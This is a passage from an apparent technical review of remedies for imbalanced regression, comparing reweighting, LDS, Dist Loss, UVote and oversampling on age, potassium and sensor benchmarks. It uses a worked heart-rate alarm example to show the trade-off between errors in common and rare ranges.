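Training with inverse weights should give the same predictions as Balanced MSE, at least with unlimited data and a flexible model. In a synthetic test with one input, however, the weighted fit got worse as the training targets became more skewed, probably because it relied on a few examples with very large weights. Balanced MSE stayed close to the true line in the same test.

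An *ensemble* combines several predictors. UVote attaches two or three output heads to one network and trains each to estimate its own uncertainty, so that the final prediction can rely on the head with the lowest estimated uncertainty. REBAGG, another ensemble method, trains each predictor on a different sample of the data, drawn to favour rare values.

### Results on the original benchmarks

For each of four benchmarks, the table shows the combination with the lowest rare-range error among those that Yang and colleagues tested. "Common" and "rare" mean many-shot and few-shot, and the errors are MAEs except for room distance, which uses root-mean-square error:

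| Benchmark | Remedy | Common range | Rare range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgeDB-DIR (years) | Square-root weights, feature smoothing | 6.62 → 7.10 | 13.67 → 9.98 |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR (years) | Square-root weights, LDS, feature smoothing | 7.23 → 7.20 | 26.33 → 22.19 |
| NYUD2-DIR (metres) | LDS, feature smoothing | 0.59 → 0.67 | 2.12 → 1.88 |
| SHHS-DIR (points) | Inverse weights, LDS, feature smoothing | 12.47 → 11.12 | 16.94 → 15.07 |

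These gains are somewhat larger than they would be on new data, because they come from the best of many combinations, chosen by test score. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, the remedy doesn't increase the error at common ages, but the error at rare ages is still three times as large. On the health scores, the error falls for both rare and common values, so the untreated model must have been less accurate than its inputs allowed.

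Adding artificial examples worked less well. On AgeDB-DIR, SMOGN reduced the few-shot MAE to 12.09 years but raised the many-shot MAE by a year, to 7.64. On the sentence-similarity benchmark, SMOTER and SMOGN both raised the few-shot mean squared error from 0.98 to more than 1.15. *Local Distribution-Based Adaptive Oversampling for Imbalanced Regression* criticises the arbitrary thresholds that many such methods use to separate rare examples from frequent ones. But in *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression*, a new variant of SMOGN did better with neural networks than the existing methods.

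Remedies also help a little at target values with no training examples. When Yang and colleagues removed all training photographs for some age ranges, LDS and feature smoothing reduced the MAE from 16.13 to 13.71 years for missing ages within the range of the training data, and from 18.19 to 17.02 years for ages outside it. The gain was probably smaller outside the range because those ages have training examples on only one side.

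### Potassium from a heart recording

The trade-off is much steeper for potassium levels predicted from ECGs. Nie and colleagues tested several remedies, including their own, Dist Loss. During training, Dist Loss sorts the predictions for a batch of examples and compares them with a sorted list of target values in their usual proportions. Predictions that cluster around the average differ from this list, so the model has to spread them out. The errors below are MAEs in mmol/L:

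| Training | Common range | Rare range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| LDS | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| Dist Loss, absolute-error version | 0.46 | 1.47 |
| LDS, then Dist Loss | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| Dist Loss | 0.61 | 1.33 |
| Balanced MSE | 0.61 | 1.42 |

Dist Loss reduces the rare-range error by a quarter and more than doubles the common-range error. The overall MAE falls from 1.24 to 1.04, but only because the test set is balanced. In a hospital with 95% of its patients in the common range and 5% in the rare range, the overall MAE would rise from 0.35 to 0.64. The change would be worthwhile there only if an error of a given size did about 14 times as much harm in the rare range as in the common one.

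Errors at normal potassium levels after rebalanced training seem to matter, though Nie and colleagues consider them of little concern. The normal range is only 2 mmol/L wide, so an average error of 0.6 will put some healthy patients outside it, and each of them may need a blood test.

In the table, Dist Loss has the same common-range error as Balanced MSE and a lower rare-range error, so it is the better of the two regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. Choosing between LDS and Dist Loss requires judging how much each kind of error matters.

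In these experiments, Dist Loss and Balanced MSE retrain only the last layer of an already trained network. That layer computes a weighted sum of the features, so the network learns no new features from the recordings. The experiments on AgeDB-DIR also retrain only the last layer. There, Dist Loss cut the few-shot MAE from 12.89 to 9.12 years but raised the many-shot MAE from 6.56 to 7.57. Much of the effect of these methods therefore comes from reweighting features that the network had already learned.

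### Results on sensor data

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from pictures. An April 2026 review by Puetz and colleagues surveyed fifteen papers that introduce such methods. Fourteen tested them on images and only three on time series, each with a different dataset. The group's later benchmark applies six existing methods to nine sensor tasks, with ten training runs each. The scores below are geometric means of the balanced error relative to a constant prediction, so lower is better:

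| Method | Score | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UVote | 0.173 | ±0.006 |
| LDS | 0.200 | ±0.015 |
| Square-root weights | 0.208 | ±0.020 |
| Focal-L1 | 0.214 | ±0.012 |
| Untreated | 0.216 | ±0.016 |
| ConR | 0.234 | ±0.027 |
| RnC | 0.331 | ±0.036 |

Focal-L1 gives more weight to examples with large current errors, whatever their target value. ConR and RnC train the network to produce similar features for examples with similar targets. Four of the six methods beat the untreated network, but only UVote's improvement and RnC's deterioration are clearly larger than the variation between runs.

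The untreated networks in this table were trained on absolute error. When Puetz and colleagues trained the same type of network on squared error, with no remedy for imbalance, it scored 0.174, practically the same as UVote. Squared error gives more weight to large errors, which often occur on rare values. Developers who train on absolute error should therefore try squared error before anything more complicated. It is also unclear how much UVote would improve a network already trained on squared error.

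No method is best everywhere. UVote reduced the score for a racing car's sideways speed from 0.251 to 0.085, but hardly changed the score for PM10 (0.687 to 0.679). LDS reduced the PM10 score to 0.477, equivalent to a fall in balanced MAE from 242 to about 168. A squared loss alone reduced the PM10 score only to 0.642, so the weights evidently mattered. On another driving task, none of the six methods beat the untreated network. *Imbalanced regression pipeline recommendation* similarly finds that the best strategy depends on the model, the dataset and the measure of error.

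The error curves fit what Puetz and colleagues know about the noise in each task. Focal-L1 improved predictions at high heart rates and slightly improved them elsewhere, in a task where similar inputs have fairly similar targets. LDS worsened predictions for common PM10 levels, in a task where very high levels are hard to tell apart using the inputs. Giving rare examples more weight in such a task also amplifies any noise they contain.

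Two choices in the experiments could have affected the comparison. Puetz and colleagues tuned each remedy's settings for each dataset by balanced MAE, which favours the remedies. But for most methods they kept the version of the network with the lowest ordinary MAE on validation data, which favours accuracy at common values.

Results in rare ranges also remained unstable. Even with the best remedy on each dataset, the error varied more between training runs in bins with fewer examples, and this relationship was about as strong as for the untreated network, or stronger. UVote lowered the average error for the car's sideways speed, but its results still varied between runs in the sparse bins. A developer who retrains with a remedy may therefore get a model that is much better or worse in the rare range than the published average.

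### Why some trade-off is unavoidable

The conditional mean has the lowest mean squared error that the inputs allow, so a model with a lower error than the conditional mean in the rare range must have a higher error elsewhere. A badly fitted model can improve both in the rare range and elsewhere, but only until it reaches the conditional mean.

The gym class shows what this means for alarms. Suppose the wristband warns everyone with a predicted heart rate above 130, and 228 of 10,000 people really are above 130. Square-root weights, in an ideal model, undo part of the shrinkage, and inverse weights undo all of it:

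| Prediction | Average prediction at 145 | Mean squared error | High heart rates caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional mean | 131 | 69 | 54 | 27 |
| Square-root weights | 137 | 74 | 103 | 107 |
| Inverse weights (the raw reading) | 145 | 100 | 156 | 324 |
| Conditional mean of four readings | 140 | 22 | 137 | 38 |

Square-root weights look like a sensible compromise here. A model trained with them detects nearly twice as many high heart rates as the conditional mean, and its mean squared error is only 7% higher, but it produces four times as many false alarms.

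But retraining wasn't necessary for any of this. All three predictions from a single reading put people in the same order, so the gym could keep the conditional mean and lower the alarm threshold from 130 to about 121. As with inverse weights, it would catch 156 people and raise 324 false alarms, but the displayed heart rates would still be right on average among people shown the same number. If a remedy stretches the predictions without changing their order, lowering the threshold has the same effect on alarms. Retraining is more useful when it changes the order, which a developer can check by comparing the models at thresholds that give the same number of false alarms.

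### Better inputs, more rare cases and other alternatives

Averaging four independent readings catches 137 high heart rates with 38 false alarms. Inverse weights catch 156, but with 324 false alarms. No reweighting of a single reading can match the averaged result. Nie and colleagues similarly note that the single-lead ECGs they use contain limited information about potassium, and all the methods they plot still pull predictions toward the average. Adding more leads or data on the patient's kidney function might help more than changing the loss function again, though their experiments don't test this.

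Collecting real rare cases helps when the model hasn't yet learned to use all the information in the inputs. A new photograph of a toddler adds a face that wasn't in the training data, whereas an artificial example only recombines existing ones. But more examples don't reduce the noise in the inputs. Adding only rare ones without adjusting their weights also pushes predictions toward the rare ranges, as reweighting does, and this by itself increases false alarms.

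With a model that predicts a full distribution, users can choose their own trade-off between misses and false alarms. For someone with a wristband reading of 130, the conditional mean is 121, but there is a 13% chance that the true heart rate is above 130. A warning at that probability makes sense if a miss does at least 6.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Warning only when the conditional mean exceeds 130 requires a 50% chance, which suits users for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. With square-root weights, the required chance is 29%, which suits users for whom a miss is 2.5 times as harmful. Retraining with weights fixes one ratio for everyone, while a predicted distribution lets a cardiac patient and an athlete use different ones. The predicted probabilities still have to be right in the tails, where there are few cases to check them against.

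Doubtful cases can also go to a person or a better instrument. If the gym gave a chest strap to everyone with a wristband reading above 130, it would need 480 measurements for 10,000 people. Assuming the strap is accurate, it would confirm the 156 high heart rates and clear the 324 false alarms. The gym would still miss the other 72 people with high heart rates because their wristbands read 130 or lower. Handing over a case helps only if the recipient has information the model lacks. A nurse with a blood test can correct a potassium estimate, but a person looking at the ambiguous face can't judge its age any better than the model.

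Sending cases to a second model that specialises in the rare range has a similar difficulty. The choice of which cases to send has to depend on the input, because nobody knows the true value yet. A model trained only on people with heart rates above 130 predicts a high heart rate for everyone, so every ordinary case sent to it by mistake becomes a false alarm.
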